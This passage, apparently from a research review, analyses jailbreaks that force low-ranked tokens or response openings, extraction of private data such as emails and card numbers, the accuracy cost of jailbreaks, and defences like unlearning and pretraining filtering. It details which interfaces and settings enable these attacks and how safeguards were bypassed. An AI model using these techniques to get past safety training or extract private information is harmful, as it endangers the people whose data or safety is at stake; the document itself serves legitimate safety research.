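Struppek and colleagues normally forced the opening at the start of the reasoning. In successful attempts on DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, nearly all the harmful content appeared in the reasoning, and the final answer was often a refusal. The team still counted these responses as successes because the reasoning was usually well organised and often contained step-by-step instructions. That makes sense for an open-weight model, whose user can read the reasoning, but on a hosted service that withheld it, the user would see only the refusal.

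These responses also complicate the usual view that a refusal happens at the first word. The model could write harmful reasoning at length and still refuse when it began its final answer, perhaps because training had taught it to refuse at the start of an answer. The study does not test this explanation.

GPT-OSS behaved differently. When the team forced an opening in its reasoning, the 120B version usually explained why the request was not allowed and then refused, and the any-success rate was only 25 percent. When the team left the reasoning empty and forced the opening of the final answer instead, the rate was at least 99 percent for both sizes of GPT-OSS. The weights were the same in both tests, so the resistance depended on the model being able to reason. An opening written specifically for GPT-OSS worked on 92 percent of requests even when the model reasoned, so reasoning offered much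 less protection against someone who had studied the model.

The team also tried ending the reasoning stage before it began in several other models. This often worked, but the responses tended to be less detailed, and the newer Qwen models mostly reasoned anyway. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, a tailored opening raised the success rate from 32 to 55 percent, and cutting the reasoning short after that opening raised it to 84 percent.

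Struppek and colleagues see these two models as a sign of progress, and the results partly support this view. The models resisted general-purpose openings better than earlier ones did, but much of that resistance disappeared under openings that the team wrote without extensive tuning. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also turn off its reasoning, although this may make its answers less accurate.

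### Five visible alternatives

Zhang and colleagues also interrogated three hosted models from 2022 and 2023 through OpenAI's text completion interface, which at the time showed the five highest-ranked tokens at each position and continued any text a user sent. For comparison, they ran Llama 2 70B under the same limit of five alternatives. The first two columns below give the number of successes on the same 50 questions, and the last two cover the tests without a forced opening.

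| Model | Successes with low-ranked forcing | Successes with a forced opening added | Average interventions | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 38 (76%) | 38 (76%) | 4.5 | 36 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct-0914 | 38 (76%) | 38 (76%) | 4.3 | 33 |
| text-davinci-003 | 23 (46%) | 46 (92%) | 14.0 | 104 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4 (8%) | 33 (66%) | 2.4 | – |

More rounds would not have helped, because with so few alternatives the program made the same choices every time. The gap between Llama 2 and the two GPT-3.5 models is still large. Zhang and colleagues conclude that commercial models pose a greater threat because they have more advanced knowledge and power. A simpler explanation is that the GPT-3.5 models had weaker refusal training, so a willing first word was more often among the top five. Llama 2 70B had the material too, since it answered nearly every question in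 the full search. The table does not show how often the hosted models complied without interference, but the average of more than four interventions suggests that they usually resisted at some point.

With a forced opening added, text-davinci-003 succeeded on 46 questions, more than either GPT-3.5 model, and needed far fewer interventions. Most of its earlier failures must therefore have come from the narrow choice of tokens, not from a lack of knowledge. This counts against the team's explanation, which is that they suspect the model did worse than the others because it was less capable and knew less about harmful subjects.

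With Llama 2, five alternative tokens were almost useless at the point where the model normally refuses, but they were enough for 33 of the 50 questions once an extra opening was added to the response. Limiting the number of visible tokens therefore protects a model much better if users also cannot write the start of its response.

### Which controls remain

OpenAI still documents both kinds of token-level control. According to *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its main chat interface, developers can request up to 20 of the most probable tokens at each position, four times as many as the Purdue team saw. A setting called logit bias adds a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of chosen tokens. A bias of −100 should ban a token, and 100 should make it the only choice. In the Lisbon model, a bias of −100 on the three refusal words would have nearly the same effect as a logit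 mask.

The page, as it stood in October 2026, warns that support for such settings varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. According to a mirrored copy, dated August 2025, of Microsoft's documentation for the OpenAI models it hosts, reasoning models did not support token probabilities, logit bias or changes to temperature. A developer on OpenAI's own forum, in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message indicating that token probabilities are not available for reasoning models. Neither source is a definitive account of OpenAI's current rules, but both are consistent with the page's warning.

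Some OpenAI models let a developer turn reasoning off, which might restore these settings. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's page for its flagship model, lists reasoning levels from low to max, with no option to turn reasoning off. If the restriction applies to every model while it is reasoning, nobody outside OpenAI can see Astra's alternative tokens through the ordinary interface.

Even seeing 20 alternative tokens would not be enough to repeat the Purdue test, which needed an interface that would continue a half-written response. The chat interface takes a list of messages and returns a new message, so a developer has no obvious way to make the model continue from a chosen alternative.

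In mid-2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* called forced openings a "powerful technique" and recommended them for purposes such as keeping to a required format. But according to Anthropic's *migration guide* for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, a request with a forced opening now returns an error, as it did on Fable 5. Developers also cannot turn off the model's reasoning.

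Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference for its main interface, still describes forced openings for models that support them. It makes one exception for models that do not. If a model refuses partway through a response, a developer can pass the unfinished text to a substitute model to continue. The text must be what the first model wrote, so developers cannot use this route to supply their own words. As of late November 2026, the page's list of settings does not include token probabilities, logit bias or temperature.

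Both companies do let developers require a response in a fixed format, such as a form with named fields. This indirectly constrains the model's choice of tokens, so it may suppress refusals, as a required letter did in two open models. It is unclear whether that result holds for hosted models. OpenAI's interface has a separate field for refusals, which may let a model decline without breaking the format.

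These changes cover only two companies, and Struppek and colleagues noted in early 2026 that several providers still supported forced openings. Providers can also check requests and responses with filters that run outside the model. A refusal on a hosted service may therefore come from a filter, and such a refusal is not evidence of what training did to the weights.

Restricting token access also makes it harder for outsiders to study refusals. The token-by-token measurements that Park and colleagues made on open models need either every logit or the probabilities of a chosen list of words, but hosted services normally return only a short list of top tokens. The Purdue team's results on hosted models are now about three years old, and no one appears to have published similar tests of current flagship models. Only the companies, or researchers to whom they give deeper access, could probably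 run such tests.

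## Does a forced answer show what the model knows?

Suppose a developer trains a model never to discuss Lisbon, and a user forces it to give the opening hours of a small museum there. The model writes that the museum is open from ten to six and closed on Mondays. It may have learned the hours from the museum's website, which would count as knowledge. It may be repeating hours that many museums keep. It may also have made the hours up and been wrong, or guessed and happened to be right.

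The text looks the same in all four cases. To tell them apart, a tester needs to know how likely a model without the information is to write it.

### What a correct answer is worth

The strength of a correct answer as evidence is a ratio:

P(correct | model knows) / P(correct | model does not know)

Statisticians call this a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means the answer provides no evidence, and a ratio of 18 multiplies the odds that the model has the knowledge by 18. The table assumes that a model with the knowledge answers correctly 90 percent of the time.

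| Question | Chance of a correct answer without the knowledge | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 50% | 1.8 |
| Multiple choice with four options | 25% | 3.6 |
| The capital of Portugal, as in the earlier example | 5% | 18 |
| The last four digits of a phone number | 0.01% | 9,000 |
| The same four digits, with 500 different guesses allowed | 5% | 18 |

The last row is relevant to forcing because interrogation programs try hundreds of alternatives. If a tester who already knows the number searches 500 outputs for it, finding it is much weaker evidence than finding it in a single answer.

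Nobody can fill in such a table for most of the questions in the Purdue study, because nobody knows how often a model without the relevant knowledge would write a convincing page of instructions.

### Fifty harmless questions

Zhang and colleagues assumed the model had the knowledge, which they say is usual in jailbreak research, and rated responses only for relevance, completeness and clarity. Wrong opening hours for the museum would pass all three checks. To notice errors, the raters would also have needed expertise in subjects from tax law to virology. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Jailbreak Tax* that the whole field has this problem, because it takes an expert to decide whether harmful instructions would work, and a model acting as judge may lack the expertise too.

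The Purdue team tested forced answers on harmless questions but did not report how many were correct. The researchers drew 50 random questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts from several articles, and forced ten answers to each. None of the answers was toxic, and the researchers call all of them reasonable, but a fluent wrong answer might also seem reasonable. HotpotQA includes a correct answer to every question, so they could have compared the accuracy of the forced answers with the model's normal accuracy.

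Zhang and colleagues also suggest, but do not test, that forcing many alternative answers could help detect hallucinations, which are fluent falsehoods. For example, a tester could force the museum answer to begin in twenty different ways. If the hours changed each time, the model would probably be making them up. If they stayed the same, the model would more likely have learned them, though a common misconception would be just as stable.

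### Three addresses and a password

The team knew the right answers in its two privacy tests. In one, it gave Llama 2 70B the names and locations of three of the paper's authors and asked for their email addresses. The model normally refuses such requests, but under interrogation it gave all three addresses correctly. In the other, the team gave the model personal details such as names and birth dates and asked it to infer each person's likely weak password. The model got one of three right. Zhang and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether the model had memorised the information or was good at guessing.

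The email result looks more like memory. The paper's first page lists addresses for all five authors. Two contain only letters from the author's name, which a model might guess, but the other three end in three or four digits. Any three authors would include at least one of these. If the team tested the listed addresses, the model had to get at least one number of three or more digits right, and a single guess at a three-digit number would succeed once in 1,000 times. However, the paper does not report which addresses the team used or how many outputs it looked through. Academics also publish their addresses on papers and web pages, so the model may have memorised public information.

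The model more likely guessed the password. The team asked it to infer the password from personal details, and a password built from such details is weak because other people can work it out. The result may still matter for security, but it is poor evidence that the model had stored the password.

### Facts placed in the prompt

Two members of the Purdue team later helped run a test in which the source of the information was known. Zhou, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Exploiting the Shadows*, simulated a service that looks up two private documents and puts them in the model's prompt along with the user's question. The user was not supposed to see the documents, and the prompt included examples of the model declining to reveal them. The program then forced low-ranked tokens, much as in the interrogation study. An attempt counted as a success only if the response contained every sentence of a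 document.

Without forcing, Llama 3 8B never revealed a whole document from a collection of corporate emails in response to a set of reworded requests. Forcing led it to reveal 13 percent of the documents in full and raised the average share of sentences it repeated from 13 to 74 percent.

The results were uneven across datasets. Zhou and colleagues say their method consistently beat a rival method that uses a forced opening, but in their table, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct revealed 17 percent of the texts of American bills under their method and 32 percent under the rival.

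The team also generated email addresses, phone numbers and credit card numbers, added them to the documents, and asked the models for them by the owner's name. The table shows how often each model gave the complete, correct card number.

| Model | Reworded requests without forcing | Low-ranked forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.7% | 53.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 29.1% | 54.2% |
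| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 42.5% | 66.7% |
| Vicuna 13B | 51.7% | 53.3% |

A model cannot plausibly guess a whole card number, and it could not have learned these in pretraining because the team had just made them up. Each correct number is therefore nearly conclusive evidence that the model had the information and that forcing extracted it. Llama 3 8B revealed almost none of the numbers without forcing, so its refusals were hiding information that was still available.

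But the information was in the prompt, and the model only had to copy it. Recalling something from pretraining is much harder, because the model has to reconstruct it from its weights.

Zhou and colleagues also found that a model's scores differ when it copies and when it writes new text, presumably because it is more confident when copying. They trained a classifier on these scores, and it distinguished copied sentences from new ones with 88 to 94 percent accuracy, depending on the model. This could help a user who cannot check an answer. However, the classifier only learned to recognise copying from the prompt, and a model can be confident about a false belief.

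### Phone numbers from the training data

The researchers then looked for information that could only come from the weights. They asked the models for the phone numbers of 500 people from the Enron emails, a public collection of messages from a bankrupt energy company that the researchers say was in the pretraining data.

Given only a name, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B gave the right number for 0.4 percent of people, with or without forcing. When the request included the roughly 150 tokens that come before the number in the original text, forcing raised the rate from 0.8 to 1.8 percent, or from four people to nine. With the same context, forcing raised the rate from 10 to 16 percent for GPT-J, an older open model without refusal training. Zhou and colleagues suggest that GPT-J's smaller training set made each item easier to memorise.

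Refusal training does not explain the low rate for Llama 3. Its base model, which has no such training, gave the right number for about ten people under the same conditions. Zhou and colleagues suggest that later training may have made models forget some data, but a difference of one person in 500 does not support this. Most of the numbers were probably never stored in a form that either version could recall.

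Zhou and colleagues argue that even these low rates are evidence of memory, because the last four digits of a phone number are effectively random and a guess would be right less than once in 10,000 times. That holds if the program settles on a single answer, as they say it must. But it searched as many as 500 candidates, and the success rate kept rising with the number of candidates. If a number counted as correct whenever it appeared among the candidates, a model that already had the first six digits could be right 5 percent of the time by luck.

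In a further test, the team tried forcing on a hosted model, using about 150 email addresses and phone numbers from websites. Forcing produced 4 percent of the email addresses when the request gave only the person's name, and 36 percent when it also gave their employer or similar details. For phone numbers, the rates were 1 percent and 2 percent. An employer's name makes an email address much easier to guess, since many companies use a standard format based on staff names, but it gives little help with the last digits of a phone number. Many of the email addresses were therefore probably good guesses. The phone numbers are better evidence of memory, but 1 percent of a set this size is only one or two people.

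### Secrets that researchers put there

Cywiński's team, which built the Taboo models, later extended the approach in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. One new model learned to treat every user as a woman, and another to treat every user as a man. Their training conversations never stated the user's gender but gave advice that suited it, and the models learned to deny knowing it. A third kind of model followed an encoded instruction and would not reveal it.

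Before trying to force out the secrets, the researchers checked that each model had learned its secret. They asked the gender models questions with two possible answers, where the right one depended on the user's gender. The original models did little or no better than chance on such tests, while the trained ones did about as well as a model that had been told the secret outright.

A smaller model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess the secret from the evidence each technique produced. With forced openings, it succeeded more than 90 percent of the time for the gender models and the encoded instructions. Always guessing the same gender would have been right half the time across the two gender models, so their result is well above chance. Forced openings again worked poorly on the Taboo models, but asking for the secret word in another language noticeably improved the results.

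The study also included a comparison that the interrogation experiments lacked. The researchers applied the techniques that read a model's internal activity to the original models, which had never learned the secrets. The auditor did no better with this evidence than without it, and sometimes did worse, except on the encoded instructions, because the original model could already decode some of them. The team therefore had good reason to believe that the signal came from the secret and not from the auditor's guesswork. However, the comparison tested the internal techniques only on ordinary requests, not with forced openings.

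The internal techniques worked less well when a user asked for the secret directly. The researchers explain that a model can refuse such a request without using the secret, so it represents the secret internally in only some of its responses. This complicates the Purdue team's view that the answer is hidden in the scores when the model refuses. The knowledge may be in the weights but have little influence on the scores until the model has to write the words that depend on it.

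Secrets trained into a model may also be easier to find than knowledge from pretraining. In an earlier draft, the team trained the models only on the secret, which biased their internal activity so much that techniques relying on the models' internals looked unrealistically good. For the final version, the team mixed in ten times as many unrelated conversations. They warn that secrets from longer, more complex training may be spread more widely through the network.

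### Can forcing spoil a good answer?

A wrong answer is also hard to interpret, because getting past the refusal may itself make the answer worse. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that jailbreaks that got around a model's safety training also tended to make it less capable. Nikolić and colleagues built a cleaner test of this effect, which they call the jailbreak tax.

They needed questions with known answers that a model would nonetheless refuse, so they took harmless questions and taught Llama 3.1 models to refuse them. Some models learned to refuse school mathematics and others learned to refuse biology. The team still had the original models, so it knew how well each had done before it started refusing. It then applied eight kinds of jailbreak and calculated the tax as

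(A₀ − A₁) / A₀

where A₀ is the original model's accuracy and A₁ is the accuracy of the jailbroken model on the questions it answered.

The original Llama 3.1 70B solved 94 percent of the mathematics problems. A version made to refuse them was then attacked with PAIR, a jailbreak in which another model keeps rewording the request until it gets an answer. Only about 8 percent of the resulting answers were correct, which is 91 percent lower than the original's accuracy. Retraining the refusing model on ordinary questions and answers largely restored its accuracy, which shows that it still had the ability.

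The researchers found no clear link between how often a jailbreak got an answer and how often the answer was right. One method, which fills the prompt with examples of an assistant that complies, got answers to fewer than 20 percent of the biology questions, but those answers were nearly as accurate as the original model's. The researchers measured the loss of accuracy only on questions that the model answered, so they would underestimate it for a jailbreak that worked mainly on easy questions.

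The tax can also be misleading for multiple-choice questions. Llama 3.1 70B originally got 79 percent of the biology questions right, and random guessing among four options would get 25 percent. If a jailbreak made the model guess every answer, the tax would be only 68 percent. A tax of 20 percent would mean the model had lost about 29 percent of its accuracy above random guessing.

In another test, the refusal came from a model's existing safety training. The team reworded school math problems to involve dangerous objects or crimes, which made Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse most of them. It also made versions about unicorns and magic potions to check that unusual wording alone did not confuse the model. Two jailbreaks got answers to more than 99 percent of the dangerous-sounding problems, but accuracy fell by up to 26 percent.

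### Do stronger models lose less?

Nikolić and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduced accuracy about as much in the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as in much smaller versions. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that more capable Claude models lost less accuracy. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five models and tested them on five sets of science questions. The average relative loss was 33 percent for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and 8 percent for Opus 4.6 when it reasoned at length.

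Both findings can be true, because the jailbreaks were different. Zhu and colleagues used 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which put the question into a code that the model had to decode before answering. Better models are better at decoding, and Zhu and colleagues identify this as a strong contributor to the trend. They also report the best result from ten ways of asking each question. This suits an estimate of what a determined attacker could get, but it may somewhat overstate how well the jailbroken models perform.

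Accuracy fell more on reasoning than on recall. Across all the models, it dropped by 22 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and by 12 percent on biology questions that depend mostly on remembered facts. Zhu and colleagues call this pattern suggestive because they had only five sets of questions. If it holds more widely, a forced answer would be better evidence of the facts a model has learned than of the problems it can solve.

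### Mathematics after a forced opening

Forcing tokens leaves the question unchanged, so it might harm the model's answers less than rewording or encoding the question does. Struppek and colleagues measured the harm from forced openings on GPQA Diamond and MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. They tested only three models because the tests take a lot of compute.

Both versions of Qwen3-Next lost little or nothing on the mathematics under most openings, and some openings slightly improved their scores. The worst losses came from openings that garbled the text. But OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, which solved 96.2 percent of the problems without a forced opening, lost between 10 and 54 percentage points under almost every kind of opening when its reasoning was left empty and its final answer was forced to begin with a set opening. The average loss on the science questions was about 15 points.

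The GPT-OSS test both forced the model's first words and removed its reasoning stage. An opening written specifically for the model, which let it reason, lowered its scores by only 4.8 points on the mathematics questions and 4.1 on the science questions, so most of the drop in the original test probably came from the missing reasoning. As with the wholesale word bans in Kamijo and colleagues' experiments, a tester could easily mistake the effect of the method for a lack of ability.

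These questions were harmless, so the models had no reason to refuse them. Struppek and colleagues did not check whether the harmful responses were factually correct, which would have taken specialist knowledge. They expect most to be largely correct because the same models are usually accurate on harmless questions. That inference is reasonable for common subjects but weaker for weapons, because a developer may have filtered the relevant documents out of the training data. In that case, a model's accuracy in mathematics would not be evidence that its answers about weapons are correct.

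Comparing forced responses with those from edited copies that no longer refuse does not show whether the forced responses are accurate either. With a tailored opening, GPT-5.2 preferred Qwen3-Next Thinking's forced response to the edited copy's in about 29 percent of pairs, up from 8 percent with general-purpose openings. But a detailed, made-up response can also seem clear, complete and deep. Both responses also came from nearly the same weights, so they could share errors.

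### Judges that do not check facts

Automated judges have improved since the early experiments, but mostly at distinguishing responses that look useful from empty ones. *StrongREJECT* introduced a judge that improved on earlier ones by measuring how capable a response was as well as how willing the model was to answer. The paper found that earlier automated judges had greatly overstated the success of jailbreaks compared with human raters.

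*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reprints this judge's instructions. The judge records whether the model refused, then rates the response from 1 to 5 for how convincing and how specific it is, choosing the higher rating when in doubt. It must mention any errors in its written comments, but it doesn't score truth separately. The invented museum hours would score well because they are specific and easy to believe.

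*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six judges with human labels. Although five of them ran on the same underlying model, the judges' rates of agreement with people varied enough to change conclusions about whether a jailbreak works. The *StrongREJECT* judge was one of the two best, which is good evidence that it identifies what people regard as a successful jailbreak. But if people cannot tell a working procedure from a plausible one, agreement with them does not show that the judge's verdicts are correct.

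### What a valid test would need

A tester measuring knowledge needs questions whose answers can be checked without a judge's opinion, such as numbers, names or multiple-choice answers. The answers should be hard to guess, and the tester should decide in advance how many attempts count. The program must also choose its final answer without access to the correct one.

The tester also needs to know how much forcing damages the model's answers. As with a ban on words, they can measure this by forcing answers to harmless questions that the model normally answers correctly and that match the refused ones in format and difficulty.

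The third requirement is the control missing from the Purdue study, an otherwise similar model that lacks the knowledge. Suppose the original model answers 80 percent of the questions correctly before it learns to refuse, and the model without the knowledge gets 20 percent under the same forcing, through guesses and general knowledge. If the refusing model gets 65 percent when forced, the share of the specific knowledge that forcing has recovered is

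(65 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 75 percent

If the refusing model scores only 20 percent, forcing has recovered nothing, even if every response is fluent and a judge rates most of them harmful. The harmless questions would then help show whether the knowledge was missing or forcing had made the answers worse.

Each of these elements appears somewhere in the studies above, but no study combines all three to test forcing low-ranked tokens on knowledge from pretraining. The comparison model is the hardest to get. The secret-keeping experiments already had one, because the researchers had added the secret themselves and could compare against the model they started with. For knowledge acquired in pretraining, someone has to train a model without the relevant documents or find a way to remove what an existing model learned from them.

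## Can the knowledge be removed instead of hidden?

A developer who wants a model to withstand forced tokens can train it to keep refusing, or can try to leave it with no harmful knowledge to reveal. For the second approach, Zhang and colleagues at Purdue suggest erasing harmful material through unlearning, or deliberately garbling it so that the model hallucinates when someone asks about it. Other researchers have worked on both of these ideas, on deeper refusal training, and on filtering dangerous documents out of the pretraining data.

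Each of these changes should affect the Lisbon model differently. Suppose a developer has applied one of them and a user forces the response to begin "The capital of Portugal is".

| Change to the model | Likely continuation | Is the link to Lisbon still in the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper refusal training | The model breaks off and refuses | Yes |
| Unlearning | A guess, if the unlearning worked | Only if the unlearning failed |
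| Filtered pretraining data | A guess | No, it never formed |
| False answers as a defence | Probably "Lisbon", because only an edit to the weights triggers the false answers | Yes |

### Refusing partway through an answer

Ordinary refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response, so Qi and colleagues tried to make it affect later tokens too. They built training examples from a harmful request, the start of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. For the Lisbon model, the response in such an example would be "The capital of Portugal is I can't help with that."

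The team trained the chat version of Llama 2 7B on 256 such examples. Half the time the refusal came at the start, as usual, and otherwise it came after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. To keep the model useful, the team also trained it on harmless instructions paired with its own earlier responses. The table shows how often the model gave harmful responses after this training.

| Test | Before | After |
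|---|---|---|
| 5 forced tokens | 42% | 3% |
| 10 forced tokens | 52% | 3% |
| 20 forced tokens | 56% | 3% |
| 40 forced tokens | 57% | 5% |
| GCG, on the team's 330 requests | 37% | 18% |
| GCG, on AdvBench | 66% | 19% |
| Varied decoding settings, on the team's 330 requests | 55% | 11% |

The drop under forced openings is large, but every opening in the test was shorter than the 100 tokens that the training covered, so the results don't show what the model would do later in a long answer. The test also forced the opening once and let the model continue, whereas the Purdue program would respond to a later refusal by forcing another token.

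As a made-up example, suppose that program finds that after "The capital of Portugal is", the further-trained model gives refusal words 94 percent of the probability, "Lisbon" 5 percent and "Porto" 0.1 percent. The model will nearly always refuse, but if a tester bans the refusal words, "Lisbon" rises to 83 percent. The training has made the model less likely to finish the sentence, but "Lisbon" is still 50 times as probable as "Porto", which would be hard to explain if the link between Portugal and Lisbon were gone.

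The training only slightly worsened the model's responses to ordinary requests, which beat text-davinci-003's 49.5 percent of the time, down from 51.8 percent. The model remained vulnerable to further training on harmful examples, though in several cases less so than the original.

Newer training methods suppress harmful text further into the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses each token of 200 harmful answers. On average across three models, its method suppressed the tokens between the 20th and 100th 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did. The models also resisted forced openings better. The 200 answers came from the same kind of data as the training examples, so the effect may be weaker on unfamiliar requests.

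A service could also read the model's internal activity as it writes and interrupt a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* found that inserting even one token from the marker that opens the assistant's turn makes this activity reveal far more about harmfulness than inserting an ordinary token such as a line break. But someone running an open-weight model controls the decoding and could leave that token out.

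### Unlearning and the second-ranked answer

Machine unlearning adjusts a model's weights so that it stops answering one set of questions, the forget set, and does as well as before on another, the retain set. If this succeeded completely, forcing a low-ranked token on a forget-set question could produce only a guess.

Testers often check unlearning by asking the model the forget questions under greedy decoding. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) object that this examines only one response per question. Suppose a model that was meant to unlearn the answer "Lisbon" gives "Porto" a probability of 50 percent, "Lisbon" 45 percent and "Madrid" 5 percent. Greedy decoding always produces "Porto", so the model passes, although about 45 percent of sampled answers would be right. They report that, for all the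 leading unlearning methods, plain sampling recovered most or all of the information that was supposed to have been removed.

The team proposes that testers instead calculate an upper bound on the chance that the next response leaks the information. If none of n samples leaks, the bound at 95 percent confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is 3 percent after 100 samples and 0.3 percent after 1,000. If 5 of 100 samples leak, the bound is about 10 percent. For partial leaks, such as half of a phone number, the team uses a cruder bound, which adds a margin of √(ln 20 / 2n) to the observed share of responses that reveal too much. With 1,000 samples the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so even a tester who sees no leaks can't promise a rate below 3.9 percent.

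These bounds hold only for responses that the model samples by itself, so they do not cover forced answers.

The team's remedy for leaks under sampling may have a similar gap. It adds a training goal that makes the model concentrate its probability on fewer tokens when it gets a forget question, while keeping its other answers varied. In the team's illustration, the model has to forget who Harry Potter's best friends are but still name the capital of Canada. For the Lisbon model, this training could raise "Porto" to 99 percent and cut "Lisbon" to 0.9 percent and "Madrid" to 0.1. About one sampled answer in 110 would then be right, instead of nearly one in two. But "Lisbon" would still rank second, nine times as probable as "Madrid", so a program that tried the second-ranked token would find it.

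Scholten and colleagues designed their method to improve unlearning when testers sample the model's outputs, and they report a substantial improvement. They also adjust the sampling temperature, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can set it back. Neither the improvement nor the temperature change is strong evidence that the information is gone from the weights.

### Safeguards that someone can edit away

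Several safeguards are meant to protect open-weight models from users who retrain them. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested two of them without retraining the models. TAR simulates harmful retraining while training the model and adjusts the weights so that refusals survive. SEAM arranges the weights so that harmful retraining damages the model's general abilities, and it includes an unlearning step that pushes the model away from harmful answers.

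The researchers tried one stock opening for every request. Separately, they edited the weights to remove the refusal direction. The table shows the attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of requests, as judged by another model.

| Requests | Safeguard | No attack | Forced opening | Edited weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
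| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |
| AdvBench | None | 5% | 10% | 97% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% |

Both safeguards looked strong when tested only with the forced opening. But subtracting one pattern from the weights brought back harmful answers from SEAM almost as often as from the unprotected model, even though SEAM includes unlearning. That edit can hardly teach a model new facts, so any knowledge in those answers had survived the unlearning. The judge assessed harm, not accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the content was correct.

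The researchers made 96 edited versions of each model, and the last column counts a success if any of them gave a harmful answer, which favors the attacker. With SEAM, a single version picked at random worked on about 4 percent of the BeaverTails requests. But ten versions chosen in advance using separate requests reached 70 percent, so an attacker would not need all 96.

Forced openings were more effective on smaller models. With SEAM on a Llama model of three billion parameters, the opening raised the success rate from 3 to 20 percent, the edit alone reached 41 percent, and the two together reached 80 percent. TAR resisted better, but the paper's results for it are less consistent. On a third set of requests, HarmBench, the edit's success rate against TAR is 33 percent in one table and 77 percent in another that supposedly describes the same test.

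Both safeguards generally made the models worse at following ordinary instructions. Kuo and colleagues conclude that safeguards will remain open to simple attacks if they leave harmful knowledge in place. They also propose training a model against a simulated version of the edit, which cut success rates by 10 to 20 percent.

### Leaving the documents out

If a model never trains on the relevant documents, forcing a token should not bring out the knowledge in them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text on dual-use biology, meaning biology with both peaceful and dangerous applications. The main filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist. The strict version removed every flagged document, 8.4 percent of the pretraining documents. In the final phase of training, a milder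 version passed the flagged documents to a classifier, which cleared nearly half of them. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training.

The researchers measured what the models knew with the biology questions from WMDP, which serve as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer would get 46 percent right, against 25 percent for guessing, so they removed questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a harder test in which the model scores each possible answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this test.

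The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. The test measures only how long relearning takes, and 10,000 steps isn't much for a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be the bottleneck, and they cite a cost of more than $200,000 to make the WMDP datasets and tests.

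The team also retrained the filtered models on ordinary text unrelated to biology, which is a better test for hidden knowledge. It did the same with models protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful material. Circuit breaking soon stopped working. The filtered models learned nothing about the dangerous subjects from the same text, so the text can't have supplied the answers, and the models with circuit breaking must have had the knowledge all along.

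The filtered and unfiltered models also come close to the control that the Purdue study lacked. They have the same architecture and amount of training, and the team has released them. But they are base models, so a tester would have to train both to refuse before forcing tokens on them. The team's attacks used example questions, added text, changes to internal activity and further training.

### What filtering costs

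O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. But their general-knowledge tests left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap with the filtered material. Harmless knowledge is most likely to have been lost in these fields, so the model could still be less useful to a medical student or a vaccine researcher. The team deliberately removed too much rather than too little. It also used the benchmark to define the target instead of deciding which dual-use knowledge is too dangerous to keep.

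Filtering doesn't stop a model from using facts that a user supplies. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. The filtered Lisbon model would likewise name the capital if its prompt included a page from a guidebook. Forcing a token could then produce the city's name, but this wouldn't show whether the model had learned it in pretraining. The same is true of the tests where Zhou and colleagues placed private documents in the prompt.

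Circuit breaking did stop the models from using the supplied abstracts, and combining both defences generally worked better than using either alone. No model withstood retraining together with an abstract in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for the documents may not need the model much anyway. They also suggest that the models' ability to use supplied documents could be useful, since a company could give only trusted users access to a database of dual-use material.

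Filtering also seems to work only for some kinds of harm. Other researchers found that removing toxic text from the training data did not reliably make models harder to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a model needs no precise knowledge to be willing to insult or deceive. If so, filtering would do little about the roughly 20 questions in the Purdue study that ask for persuasion, abuse or falsehood.

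### Answers that are wrong on purpose

O'Brien's team also tried to teach models false facts. It had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite documents on dangerous biology to contain errors, then added them to the training data. This did no better than filtering alone. When the team later retrained filtered models on the false documents, the models' scores often rose. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological terms to pick up cues in the test questions.

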